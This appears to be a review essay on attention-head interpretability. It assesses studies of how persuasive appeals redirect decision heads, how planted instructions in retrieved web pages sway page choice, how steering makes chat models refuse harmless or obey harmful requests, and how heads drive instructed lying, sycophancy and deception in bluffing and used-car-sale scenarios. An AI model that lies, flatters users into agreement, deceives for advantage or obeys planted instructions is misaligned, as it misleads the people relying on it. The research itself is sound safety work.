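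To measure how much of the excess arose this way, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated each patch with every later attention pattern frozen as it was in the unpatched run. This is like applying a value-only patch to the rest of the network. One of their prompts was a movie review in which changing an adjective and a verb moves a small Qwen model's answer from "great" towards "terrible". At the verb in layer 10, copying the whole state had 9% of the effect of switching to the other review, while copying along the learned direction had 86%. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%.

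In tests on six models with up to a billion parameters, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and text region.

| Quantity, summed over the tested places | Share that freezing attention removed |
|---|---|
| Effect of copying the whole state | 10% |
| Effect of the learned direction | 39% |
| Excess of the learned direction over the whole state | 58% |

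Freezing attention only at the position that produces the answer removed 43% of the excess, so most of the routing effect came from a change in where that position attended. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 places where copying the learned direction changed the output but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when they copied one other region with it. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching prompts. Freezing attention removed 75% of their total.

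Attention accounts for only part of the excess. At the last position after the final layer, where no attention remains to be changed, the learned direction for the movie review still had about three times the effect of the whole state. The training objective causes the excess whether or not attention is involved, because it rewards larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state at each place, its effect was close to that of the whole state.

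Patching a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole residual vector, but this doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching one direction, which Makelov and colleagues had validated by other means, lowered GPT-2's logit difference by 141%, compared with 124% for the whole vector. Still, if patching a learned direction works at some position, that is weak evidence that the model normally reads the relevant information there.

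### What a steering vector changes

Steering raises the same problem. To steer a model, researchers add a vector $r$ to the residual stream, often the average difference between activations on examples with and without some behaviour. Adding $r$ at one position changes both the key and the value there. Ignoring normalisation, when a head reads that position from position $i$, $r$ shifts the attention score in proportion to $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, r$ and changes the content the head reads by $W_{OV}\, r$. The model's answer may change because the position receives more attention, because it supplies different content, or both.

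If the researcher adds $r$ at every position, the score becomes proportional to

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\,r + r^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + r^\top W_{QK}\,r$$

in a model without rotary encoding. The second and fourth terms are the same for every source position $j$, so the softmax cancels them. *DISCO* (2025), which steers queries, keys and values separately, proves the corresponding result for keys: adding one vector to all of them leaves attention unchanged. The third term comes from the query and does vary with $j$. The steering can therefore still redirect attention, while it also adds $W_{OV}\, r$ to what the head takes from every position.

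*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by adding a vector only to the queries, which can affect a head only through its routing. The authors note that steering the residual stream, by contrast, changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs together. Their query vector lost most of its effect on a test of truthfulness when they removed from it the directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among keys.

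In that case, only an intervention can show which change matters. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three chat models to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering by 8.8% on average, while holding the values fixed reduced it by 64%, so this steering worked mainly through content. Wu, Hu and Zhang found nearly the reverse in Ouro, where the steered patterns reproduced almost all of the gain and the steered values none of it. Steering was effective in both studies, so its success alone would not have shown whether it worked through routing or content.

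## Persuasion: a case where attention is redirected

A persuasive passage in a prompt can make a language model abandon a correct answer. The passage might change which tokens certain attention heads attend to (their routing) or the information at those tokens. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested routing separately from the rest of a head's output in four open-weight models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

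### The task

The main dataset, NQ2, has 489 factual questions. Each has four options and nine short appeals for the same wrong option, which rely on logic, credibility or emotion. For example, when the answer is Ferdinand Magellan, an appeal for Christopher Columbus praises his skill as a navigator. The model receives the question, then the appeal, then the options labelled A to D, and must reply with one letter. In the clean version, the sentence "I don't have a preferred answer here" replaces the appeal. Both versions begin with an instruction to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user.

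On clean prompts the models answered 48–66% of the questions correctly. When the researchers added appeals to those questions, the models gave wrong answers in 34% (Gemma) to 63% (OLMo) of cases.

For the patching experiments, Sun and colleagues used the 131 questions that all four models answered correctly on clean prompts, and kept only the cases in which the model switched to the option the appeal recommended. The chosen option also had to lead the runner-up by at least 10 percentage points in both versions, because near ties could come out differently on different hardware. This left between 142 (Gemma) and 483 (OLMo) of 1,179 cases. The patching results therefore cover persuasion that clearly succeeded, and provide little evidence about why it often fails.

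In a second task, the model chose the best of four retrieved web pages, one of which contained a planted instruction to select it.

### The decision heads

Sun and colleagues first patched each head's output at the final position from the clean prompt into the persuasive one, and recorded how much the probability of the correct option rose. In Llama-3, head 24 of layer 17 (L17H24) raised it by 47.28 percentage points, and the next best head raised it by 12.00. A single head also stood out in each of Gemma and OLMo. In Qwen they selected two heads, but the cut-off was less obvious because a third raised the probability by 21.86 points. They call the selected heads "decision heads".

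The outputs of each decision head formed four clusters, one per option, roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron. A tetrahedron needs three dimensions, and in Llama-3 three dimensions accounted for 85% of the variation in the outputs. Patching only those dimensions of L17H24's output raised the correct option's probability by 50.41 points, while patching the rest of the output lowered it by 0.36 points.

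The decision heads attend mostly to the line break that ends each option. When Sun and colleagues passed each option token's vector through a head's OV circuit, the result most resembled the output cluster for that option. The head therefore copies the identity of whichever option it attends to, much as a name mover head copies a name.

If so, an appeal can change what the head writes by moving its attention. To test this, they patched only the attention pattern, using the attention weights from the clean run. The text before the list of options differed between the two prompts, but the list itself was the same, so they could transfer the weights on it.

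| Decision head | Full output, points | Pattern only, points | Pattern as share of full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, L17H24 | 47.28 | 42.10 | 89% |
| Gemma-3, L29H11 | 65.72 | 56.87 | 87% |
| OLMo-2, L18H19 | 36.42 | 27.05 | 74% |
| Qwen3, L24H31 | 36.10 | 28.16 | 78% |
| Qwen3, L24H29 | 28.36 | 19.93 | 70% |

Routing alone reproduces most of the effect in every head, and the result is strongest for Llama-3, Sun and colleagues' main example. The remaining 5 points in Llama-3 cannot be attributed to content alone, since they also include any interaction and any effect of attention to text outside the list.

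### What selects an option

A decision head's score for each position depends on a large query–key matrix. Sun and colleagues looked for a simpler description of it. They fitted one direction for the query, $u_q$, and one for the key, $u_k$, so that the product below came as close as possible to the head's real scores. Leaving out normalisation and rotary encoding, which the actual fit includes, the approximation is

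$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j \;\approx\; (u_q^\top x_i)\,(u_q^\top W_{QK}\,u_k)\,(u_k^\top x_j)$$

where $i$ is the final position and $j$ is a source. Mathematicians call this a rank-one approximation, because it compares a single direction on each side.

The first two factors are the same for every source, and the query factor was positive on every held-out prompt, so the last factor determines which option ranks highest. Sun and colleagues call $u_k$ the option-routing feature. The other factors only change how strongly attention favors the top option. For example, if two options have key values of 1 and 2, the attention weights are 0.27 and 0.73 when the other factors multiply to 1, and 0.05 and 0.95 when they multiply to 3.

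The options come after the text that sways the answer, unlike the names in the indirect-object circuit. Earlier heads can therefore copy information from the appeal into the vectors at the options, which changes the keys there.

The approximation is good but not exact. On held-out prompts, the position it ranked first received at most 0.07 less real attention, on average, than the position the head attended to most. Its top three positions overlapped with the real top three by 64–83%, depending on the head and the task.

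To test whether the feature controls the answer, Sun and colleagues removed it from all of a decision head's keys, then added it back to the key at the end of one chosen option. They did this for each of the four options on every held-out prompt, so an edit with no effect would match the chosen option exactly 25% of the time. When they added the feature back at eight times its usual standard deviation, Llama-3 picked the chosen option 56% of the time, Gemma 76%, OLMo 88%, and Qwen 90% with both heads edited.

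As a control, they steered the values at the same line break and kept attention fixed. The models then picked the target option 25% of the time and never switched to it from another. This shows that the original steering worked through routing. It is weaker evidence that content is irrelevant to persuasion, because the direction had been fitted to reproduce attention scores and there was no particular reason to expect it to matter in the values. The edit was also much larger than the feature's natural variation.

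### From the appeal to the options

To find what writes the feature, Sun and colleagues replaced the recommended option's name in each appeal with a phrase such as "a person", and kept the versions on which the model went back to the correct answer. They then patched the attention outputs of earlier layers between the original and anonymised prompts, at the option tokens only. The effects were generally largest several layers before the decision heads. The OV circuits in those layers also tended to write more strongly along $u_k$.

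An earlier layer could affect the answer without redirecting the decision heads' attention, so the researchers ran two further tests. In the first, they recorded the decision heads' attention patterns during an upstream patch and inserted them into an unpatched run, which reproduced a substantial part of the patch's effect. In the second, they applied the upstream patch but kept the decision heads' attention patterns as they were in the unpatched run, which removed a substantial part of the effect. Including a few nearby heads generally increased both the part reproduced and the part removed. The rest of the effect may pass through the decision heads' values or through other components.

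Sun and colleagues also identified individual upstream heads that attend from the options to the appeal. Patching the selected heads together moved Llama-3's answer probabilities 72% of the way from their values on the anonymised prompts to those on the original ones, and 46% of the way in the reverse direction. For Gemma the figures were 12% and 63%, so the selected heads fail to account for much of the effect in at least one direction.

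When reading from the recommended option's text, these heads gave 40% of their attention to the appeal. Each piece of the recommended name received about six times its proportional share, but over half of the attention to the appeal went to other words. The name helps but isn't necessary. When "Herodotus" was replaced by "the Father of History", with similar edits throughout, appeals still produced wrong answers 21–39% of the time, and the same decision heads had the largest effects.

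By contrast, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) relies on attention weights alone in a case study of Qwen2.5-7B. In the final layer, each token of an argument's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention, compared with 0.03% for each token of its explanation. The paper takes this as evidence that confident wording sways the model more than logic does, but supporting that conclusion would require an intervention.

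### Correcting the keys

If the decision heads can still read the identity of every option, changing the keys should be enough to restore correct answers. Sun and colleagues trained a small addition to the key matrices of the decision heads and left the rest of each model unchanged. The training rewarded correct answers under persuasion and discouraged changes to answers on clean prompts. The table gives results on held-out questions that each model had answered correctly without an appeal.

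| Model | Correct under persuasion, before | After | Gain, points | Clean answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.70% | 75.13% | 21.43 | 95.24% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 67.61% | 79.91% | 12.30 | 95.74% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 48.81% | 90.08% | 41.27 | 96.43% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.38% | 75.13% | 22.75 | 95.24% |

Training the same kind of addition on randomly chosen heads changed accuracy by less than one point. Reversing the sign of the correction made the models easier to persuade and lowered Llama-3's accuracy to 22.22%. When Sun and colleagues left one of the three kinds of appeal out of training, the correction still raised accuracy on that kind by 8.5 to 45.2 points.

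The side effect on clean prompts was one or two questions per model, but the test sets were small, so the true effect could be noticeably larger or close to zero. The side effect was much larger on the web-page task, where a separately trained correction changed 18–32% of the models' choices among pages with no planted instruction. That correction reduced how often the models chose the page with the planted instruction from 47–84% to 2–37%.

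A change to the keys cannot repair damaged content, so the gains are good evidence that the option identities remain intact after persuasion. They don't show that the corrected heads attend to whichever option is correct. Every appeal in NQ2 recommends a wrong option, so a correction that lowered attention to whatever the user recommended could also score well. That correction would fail when the user was right. Checking for this would require appeals that recommend correct options.

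### Is there a false belief in these heads?

Later tests count against the explanations that L17H24 stores a false belief or weighs the evidence incorrectly. Its OV circuit copies an option's identity whether or not the option is true, and moving the head's attention back restores most of the lost probability while its values still come from the persuasive run. The earlier finding that restoring the head's output often restores the correct answer doesn't rule out either explanation, because both would account for the difference in output between the two prompts. Both would also suggest ablating the head or rewriting its output.

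The same heads also help models respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues used questions whose correct answer was "cannot be determined" until an added passage settled them. They copied each head's output from the run with the added passage into the run without it. Copying the output of L17H24 alone switched Llama-3 to the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 cases. The rate was 47.4% for Gemma's decision head and 40.4% for OLMo's, but only 6.0% and 1.4% for Qwen's two. Ablating these heads could therefore make a model worse at using legitimate information.

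None of this settles whether the model as a whole still represents the right answer. Earlier layers might change the model's estimate of which option is correct, and the routing feature might carry that estimate. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found that probes on the line break after an option could often predict whether the option was correct. The decision heads mostly read from that position. Sun and colleagues trained probes on the option tokens in persuasive prompts. The probes distinguished the correct option from the recommended one with 81–90% accuracy on held-out questions, but a probe could do this by detecting which option the appeal had recommended, without any information about which option was correct.

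Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give clearer evidence that a model still represents the right answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions, each preceded by a statement that the user intended harm. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. In about 93% of cases the model's "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option, but the heads that select an answer often attended to the other one. The main cause was a refusal feature in the query, which lowered attention to tokens that the model had marked as harmful. Suppressing that feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary. In both studies attention moves away from the correct option, but persuasion acts mainly through the keys and harmful intent through the query, so the two failures would need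 different repairs.

### Beyond multiple choice

Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, and say it is open whether the same circuit operates when a model writes freely. Even for multiple-choice prompts, the account may depend on whether the question comes before or after the options. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* points out that a model can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, and reports that models use nearly the same heads in both orders. When the question comes last, those heads can't rely on a feature that marks the correct option, so some of the selection would have to come from the query.

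The best evidence on free-form answers concerns an earlier stage, before the model retrieves its answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies heads that pass on a user's stated opinion at this stage. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten most influential of these heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form trivia questions. The paper measures only the first token of each answer, and the comparison doesn't show how later heads select an answer when the prompt lists no options.

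The concentration in one or two heads may not hold in larger models either. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined how a model's earlier answer influences its next one. Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in the smallest instruction-tuned models, but the ten highest-ranked heads accounted for only 28–40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Heads can also change roles between tasks. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memorised facts swapped roles when the conflict between the two changed slightly. The decision heads were fairly stable by comparison, though a different head, L28H6, had the largest effect in Gemma on the web-page task.

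## Lying and sycophancy: what head-level studies establish

Sun and colleagues could conclude that persuasion redirects a head's attention because they transplanted the attention pattern by itself. Most head-level studies of lying and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, instead remove or replace a head's whole output. This is enough to show that a head matters, which is often all the researchers conclude. Some also make claims about how the heads work, and those claims need closer checking.

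### Instructed lying in Llama 2

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, told LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with high confidence, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. At first the lying model tended to answer "False" to everything. It lied more consistently when they started its reply with words such as "Oh that's an easy one!" With the best prompts, the lying model was right less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used the truth of each statement to pick the opposite answer.

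They then saved head outputs from an honest run and pasted them into a lying run at the last 25 token positions, five layers at a time. Patching every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To narrow down the set of heads, they left one head at a time out of the patch on 50 statements, and found 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, gave 83% accuracy on scientific facts, the topic used to select them. With the same prompts, the patch raised accuracy on five other topics from 3–20% to 40–72%. With a different lying instruction and a different opening for the reply, the patched model scored 89–99% on all six topics.

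Each patch replaced whole head outputs, so it changed routing and content together. The honest and lying runs also began with different instructions. A head that attended to the instruction equally strongly in both runs would still have picked up different content from it. Alternatively, the lying instruction might have drawn attention away from the statement. The experiment can't distinguish these two possibilities, and Campbell and colleagues don't claim that it does.

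A probe trained on one head's output under the honest prompt could often still tell true statements from false ones under the lying prompt, with up to about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many probes got most answers backwards, with accuracy as low as 10%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then inverts it, but they leave open whether the inverted signal represents truth, intent or something more general, such as the coming answer. Whole-output patching supports their main conclusion, which is about location.

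The effect of the patch also depended on how many positions it covered. On scientific facts, the lying model scored 4.4% without the patch. Patching the 46 heads at only the final position raised the score to 8.8%, while patching the last five positions raised it to 35.2% and the last fifteen to 70.4%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the heads wrote at earlier tokens, which later heads had to read. Attention layers before layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the choice between "True" and "False". The 46 heads could have either redirected the later heads' attention or supplied the information those heads passed on.

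Two of the study's instructions are identical except that one asks the model to answer "in a lying manner" and the other "in a truthful manner". Because they line up almost exactly, they would suit a patch that replaces only the attention patterns. If patterns from the truthful run restored correct answers while the values still came from the lying run, the instruction would be acting through these heads' routing.

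### A scratchpad in the chat template

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the tokens just before an answer. In chat models, a few fixed tokens between the user's question and the reply mark the end of one turn and the start of the next. Huan and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses these template tokens as a scratchpad for composing a lie.

They first used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to show which tokens it favours there. When told to lie about the capital of Australia, the model favoured "Canberra" in the late layers at the question mark, then several other cities at the template tokens. The model also produced early versions of its answer when telling the truth, so this pattern alone doesn't identify a mechanism for lying. The main evidence comes from four interventions,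 each averaged over 200 examples:

| Intervention | Layers with the largest effect on lying | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Set MLP outputs at the template tokens to zero | 1–15 | Processing at those tokens |
| Blocked attention from the template tokens to the subject ("Australia") | About 10 | One route |
| Blocked attention from the template tokens to the instruction ("lie") | 11–12 | One route |
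| Set all attention output at the final token to zero | About 13 | Everything that token read in that layer |

The two blocking experiments support the claim that the template tokens read the subject and the instruction. Blocking a route removes both its attention weight and its content, so these tests don't show whether attention differs between lying and truthful runs. But the claim is only that lying depends on these routes, and blocking is an appropriate test of that.

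The last intervention is less specific. Huan and colleagues interpret it as showing that attention carries the lie from the template tokens to the final token, but zeroing the attention output also removes any information the final token received from the question. In a repeat of the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they describe blocking only the route from the template tokens to the final token. This is the right test of their interpretation, and it also reduced the quality of the lies.

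They also conclude that the scratchpad is specific to lying, because zeroing MLP or attention outputs at the template tokens did little when the model answered truthfully. This remains open because the truthful prompts contained no extra instruction for the model to combine with the question. A better comparison would be a request for an Australian city other than the capital, which also calls for an answer like "Sydney" but involves no lie. If the template tokens mattered just as much there, they would be a scratchpad for instructions that change the usual answer, including instructions to lie.

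Huan and colleagues also searched for individual heads that contribute to lying. They tested the effect of setting each head's output to zero, selected the head that reduced lying most, then added the next most effective head, and so on. They count a wrong answer as a lie if the model was told to lie, and as a hallucination if it was asked normally. On questions where the model lied reliably and rarely hallucinated, zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads lowered the lying rate to the hallucination rate. In a longer example, the model had described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads zeroed, it described him as the founder of Amazon, although the prompt still asked for a made-up answer.

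This shows that obeying the instruction to lie depends on a few heads, but it doesn't show what those heads do. Some may carry the instruction to the template tokens, in which case removing those heads leaves the model with an ordinary question. Others may help select a convincing falsehood. A value-only patch from a run with an instruction to be truthful would help distinguish these roles, because it would keep the heads' attention on the instruction and change only the values they read there.

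### Shared heads for sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asks whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the user's mistake or detects it and agrees anyway. Pandey tests twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the factual prompts, the model judges whether a statement about a different question is true. Pandey calls the signal that separates false statements from true ones a "lying" direction, although the model does not have to lie in this task.

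Pandey scores each head by how much its average output at the last token differs between the two kinds of prompt:

$$w = \big\|\,\bar h^{\text{wrong}} - \bar h^{\text{right}}\,\big\|$$

Here $\bar h^{\text{wrong}}$ is the head's mean output when the user or the statement is wrong, and $\bar h^{\text{right}}$ is its mean output otherwise. The score is the length of the average change in head output, with the routing, content and interaction terms already added together.

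The highest-scoring heads for the two tasks largely overlap. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the tasks shared 40–87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. The overlap was less consistent when Pandey ranked heads by activation patching, which measures their effect on the answer. The two tasks then shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

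Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with output matrices of the same size changed the logits much less. This is good evidence that the shared heads normally suppress sycophancy in Gemma, and that removing them doesn't destroy the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

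The same result makes it less clear that the two tasks share a circuit. The heads qualified partly because their outputs differed strongly between true and false statements, but the model judged statements just as well without them. Other components may duplicate their signal, or the model may not use it to judge statements. Either way, a high score on both tasks doesn't show that a head has the same function in both.

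The direction of the effect also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads lowered sycophancy from 100% to 39%. Accuracy on the true-or-false task was at chance (50%) both before and after, so it can't show that the model kept its knowledge. The shared heads affect sycophancy in both models, but knowing that a head is shared isn't enough to predict whether removing it will raise or lower sycophancy.

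At 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages changed sycophancy by only 3 to 3.5 points. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in Llama-3.1-70B and to a low starting rate in Llama-3.3-70B. The second explanation is weak, because a rate of 3.5% could still rise substantially. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate by 27 points, but this intervention affects every component that reads the residual stream, so it doesn't test the heads alone.

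Some of the best evidence for the central claim, that models register the error and agree anyway, comes from Qwen3-8B. It agreed with the user on every held-out prompt in which the user gave a wrong answer, yet a probe trained to distinguish wrong users from right ones could also identify false statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Information about the error therefore seems to be present even when the model agrees. Whether the model uses that information, and what outweighs it, are separate questions.

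### Are the shared connections the same mechanism?

Pandey used path patching to compare how connections between attention heads affect different tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 connections on sycophancy and on factual judgement had a correlation of 0.993. Over the 216 connections shared with a third task, in which the prompt told the model to lie, the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, they ranged from 0.988 to 0.995.

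These figures are strong evidence that the same connections matter by similar amounts in both tasks. But they don't separate effects on the receiving head's query, key and value, so equal effects could come from redirected attention in one task and altered content in the other. A few very large effects can also dominate such a correlation, and Pandey's results suggest the effects are concentrated. In Phi-4, connections from shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference between clean and corrupted runs, while connections from other heads restored almost none.

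In an appendix, Pandey addresses routing and content within the shared heads of Gemma-2-2B. The top heads attend mainly to punctuation and template markers, and the tokens they attend to are much the same whether the user is right or wrong. Pandey infers that information about correctness is already in the value vectors at those tokens and that attention doesn't select it.

Pandey reports only that the attention patterns don't differ substantially. If the weights were identical, the whole change in a head's output would come from content, but small differences in weights can matter. Suppose a head's weights on two tokens go from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45, and their contents would add +20 and −20 to a logit at full attention. The routing term is 0.05 × 20 + (−0.05) × (−20) = 2. If both contents also rise by 1, the content term is 1. Someone comparing heatmaps could easily overlook the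 change in weights, although its effect is twice that of the change in content.

Pandey does not report an intervention that tests the inference. The activation patches replaced whole head outputs, so they would have had the same effect even if the appendix were wrong. A value-only patch between matched prompts, with the user right in one and wrong in the other, would settle whether the inference holds for these heads. The inference is plausible for Gemma-2-2B but has no corresponding evidence for the other eleven models.

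If the appendix is right, the top shared heads do not distinguish wrong users from right ones by where they attend. Pandey's conclusion that sycophancy is "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap" still makes sense as a claim about policy routing, the broader process by which a detected error leads to agreement instead of correction. But it does not imply that redirecting these heads' attention would repair the model. Later heads might still change where they attend in response to what the shared heads write, and testing the query, key and value connections separately would show whether they do.

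Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of better and worse replies, which lowered sycophancy from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, respectively. The training changed the models only by adding small matrices to their query and value matrices. Running the trained models with only the query additions, and then with only the value additions, would show how much of the improvement depends on each. Changed values in an early layer can alter attention in later layers, so the comparison would also need a run with attention patterns frozen.

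### Shared heads can carry different things

Sycophancy also occurs where there is no correct answer, as when a user says that pineapple belongs on pizza. Pandey found that the heads with the largest output differences for such opinions overlapped with the shared heads in five models. But the models' direction for agreeing with opinions was almost perpendicular to their direction for factual errors, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Zeroing the overlapping heads had small effects on opinions, and the sign of the effect varied between models. So the same heads can take part in two behaviours while contributing different information to each. Comparing the directions revealed this difference, which a list of important heads would have missed, even without separating routing from content.

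*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studies three kinds of sycophancy: agreement out of warmth, flattery for approval, and avoidance of conflict. System prompts gave a Gemma-2 model a persona of each kind in 948 situations. A classifier that saw only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, but linear probes on the residual stream separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14 onward. Probes still reached 96.7% accuracy when only the situation suggested the kind of sycophancy, so the persona prompts alone don't explain the separation. According to the detailed findings, the three kinds mostly use the same heads and only the warm kind uses specialised ones, although the abstract refers to distinct attention circuitry.

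Jain and colleagues also show that a signal can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Adding the directions for flattery to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the corresponding change in behaviour, and adding those for warmth reproduced 86%. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs changed the output by less than 7%, which the researchers take as evidence of redundancy. A successful repair in a head-level study could therefore work through a signal the model does not need.

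In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) make a different claim about routing. They study models that give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user replies with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Using probes, they found a small set of heads, mostly in the middle layers, whose outputs distinguished these reversals from cases where the model kept its answer. Adding a vector to the outputs of such heads lowered the reversal rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3 and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2. The same method worked less well on MLPs and the residual stream.

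Genadi and colleagues also report that the influential heads attend more than other heads to the user's expression of doubt, and suggest that this contributes to the reversals. The steering results don't test that suggestion. Steering adds a vector after a head has combined its weights and values, so it leaves the head's attention unchanged and shows only that the model responds to the head's output. The attention analysis compares influential heads with other heads, but a head could attend to the doubt just as strongly when the model keeps its answer. Showing that this attention causes reversals would require reducing it while holding the heads' values fixed, then counting how often the model still reversed its answer.

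Pandey's appendix and Genadi and colleagues' suggestion need not conflict. The appendix compares single messages in which the user is right with ones in which the user is wrong, while the suggestion concerns a challenge to an answer the model has already given. Sycophancy could depend mainly on content in one setting and on routing in the other.

### Predicting and suppressing a commitment to deceive

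In all the studies of lying discussed so far, researchers told the model to lie or asked it to judge false statements. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, instead put models in situations where deception gives them an advantage, such as a card game with bluffing or the sale of a used car with hidden defects. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so no one has to judge the model's intentions. These rules can misclassify some actions. In a maze game, for example, any direction off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it was a mistake.

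The study tested four models that write out their reasoning. To find where a model becomes likely to deceive, it generated 50 continuations from the reasoning up to a given sentence, counted how many ended in deception, and repeated this after the next sentence. If the rate rose by more than 30 percentage points, the study called that next sentence a deceptive commitment juncture. In one bluffing example, the model wrote about tactics for several sentences, and the rate jumped when it settled on a plan. A 30-point rise is about three times the standard error, so few of these jumps should be sampling noise.

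Next they trained classifiers to recognise junctures in four of the five situations and tested them on the fifth. One set of features came only from attention weights. The most useful of these features compare attention to the current sentence with attention to earlier text:

$$G = \frac{\bar a_{\text{current}}}{\bar a_{\text{current}} + \bar a_{\text{earlier}}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average attention weight per token from the last token of the sentence. If the average is 0.02 for the current sentence and 0.005 for the earlier text, $G$ is 0.8. Merrill and Srivastava pooled such features over heads and layers and included changes from one sentence to the next.

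| Features | AUROC in unseen situations, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.470–0.544 |
| Attention only | 0.641–0.729 |
| Final-layer activations | 0.645–0.714 |
| Attention and compressed activations | 0.701–0.755 |

The attention features therefore contain information about commitment that carries over to new situations, while word frequencies contain little. The attention features did better than raw activations in three of the four models, though in one of those the difference was only about one standard error. They may partly reflect simpler properties, such as sentence length or position in the reasoning, since junctures tend to come after the halfway point. A classifier given only those two properties would show how much they explain.

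For the causal test, Merrill and Srivastava took a deceptive sentence and an honest one that the same model had generated after the same text. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence and replaced the outputs of selected heads, token by token, with their outputs on the honest sentence. They had used attribution patching on the card game to select sets of 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8–8.3% of the total. In other situations, patching these heads lowered the average probability per token of the deceptive sentence by 30.7–77.3%. Patching random heads usually lowered it by less than 15%.

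The two findings together don't yet support the claim that the selected heads commit the model to deception by shifting their attention at a juncture. The attention features pool all heads, so the heads that make them predictive may not be among those selected for patching. The classifiers use attention at the end of the commitment sentence, while the patch changes the heads while the model is producing that sentence. Replacing the heads' outputs also changes routing and content together, so the suppression would occur even if the attention shifts had no effect on the outcome. Merrill and Srivastava present the results as complementary and don't claim to have shown that the attention shifts cause the deception.

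The design does make one part of the question easier to answer. Both sentences follow the same text, so the contents at all earlier positions are the same in both runs, and the change in a head's output is

$$\Delta h = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{earlier text}} \Delta A_j\, c_j \;+\; \text{terms from the new sentence}$$

A change in what a head takes from the earlier text must come from routing, while within the new sentence content can differ too. One could therefore transplant only the selected heads' attention weights on the earlier text, generate continuations and see whether deception becomes less common. Doing the same for heads outside the set would show whether the heads with the predictive shifts are also the ones with the causal effect.

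It is also unclear whether the patch suppresses deception or any sentence worded differently from the honest one. Activations from the honest sentence help predict that sentence's words, so inserting them should make any other sentence less likely. As a control, Merrill and Srivastava used activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, which had a weaker effect. But unlike the honest activations, these came from a different situation than the target sentence. Activations from a second deceptive sentence that follows the same text would be a closer control. If they lowered the target's probability as much as the honest ones did, the effect would be due to the change in wording rather than to honesty.

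Their steering experiment avoids part of this problem because it measures behaviour. In R1-Distill Qwen-7B, they added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations to the selected heads for the first 50 generated tokens. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over ten starting points in each situation. This supports the claim that the heads can influence deception, though again the steering changes the heads' outputs and not their attention.

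### Feature graphs of concealment

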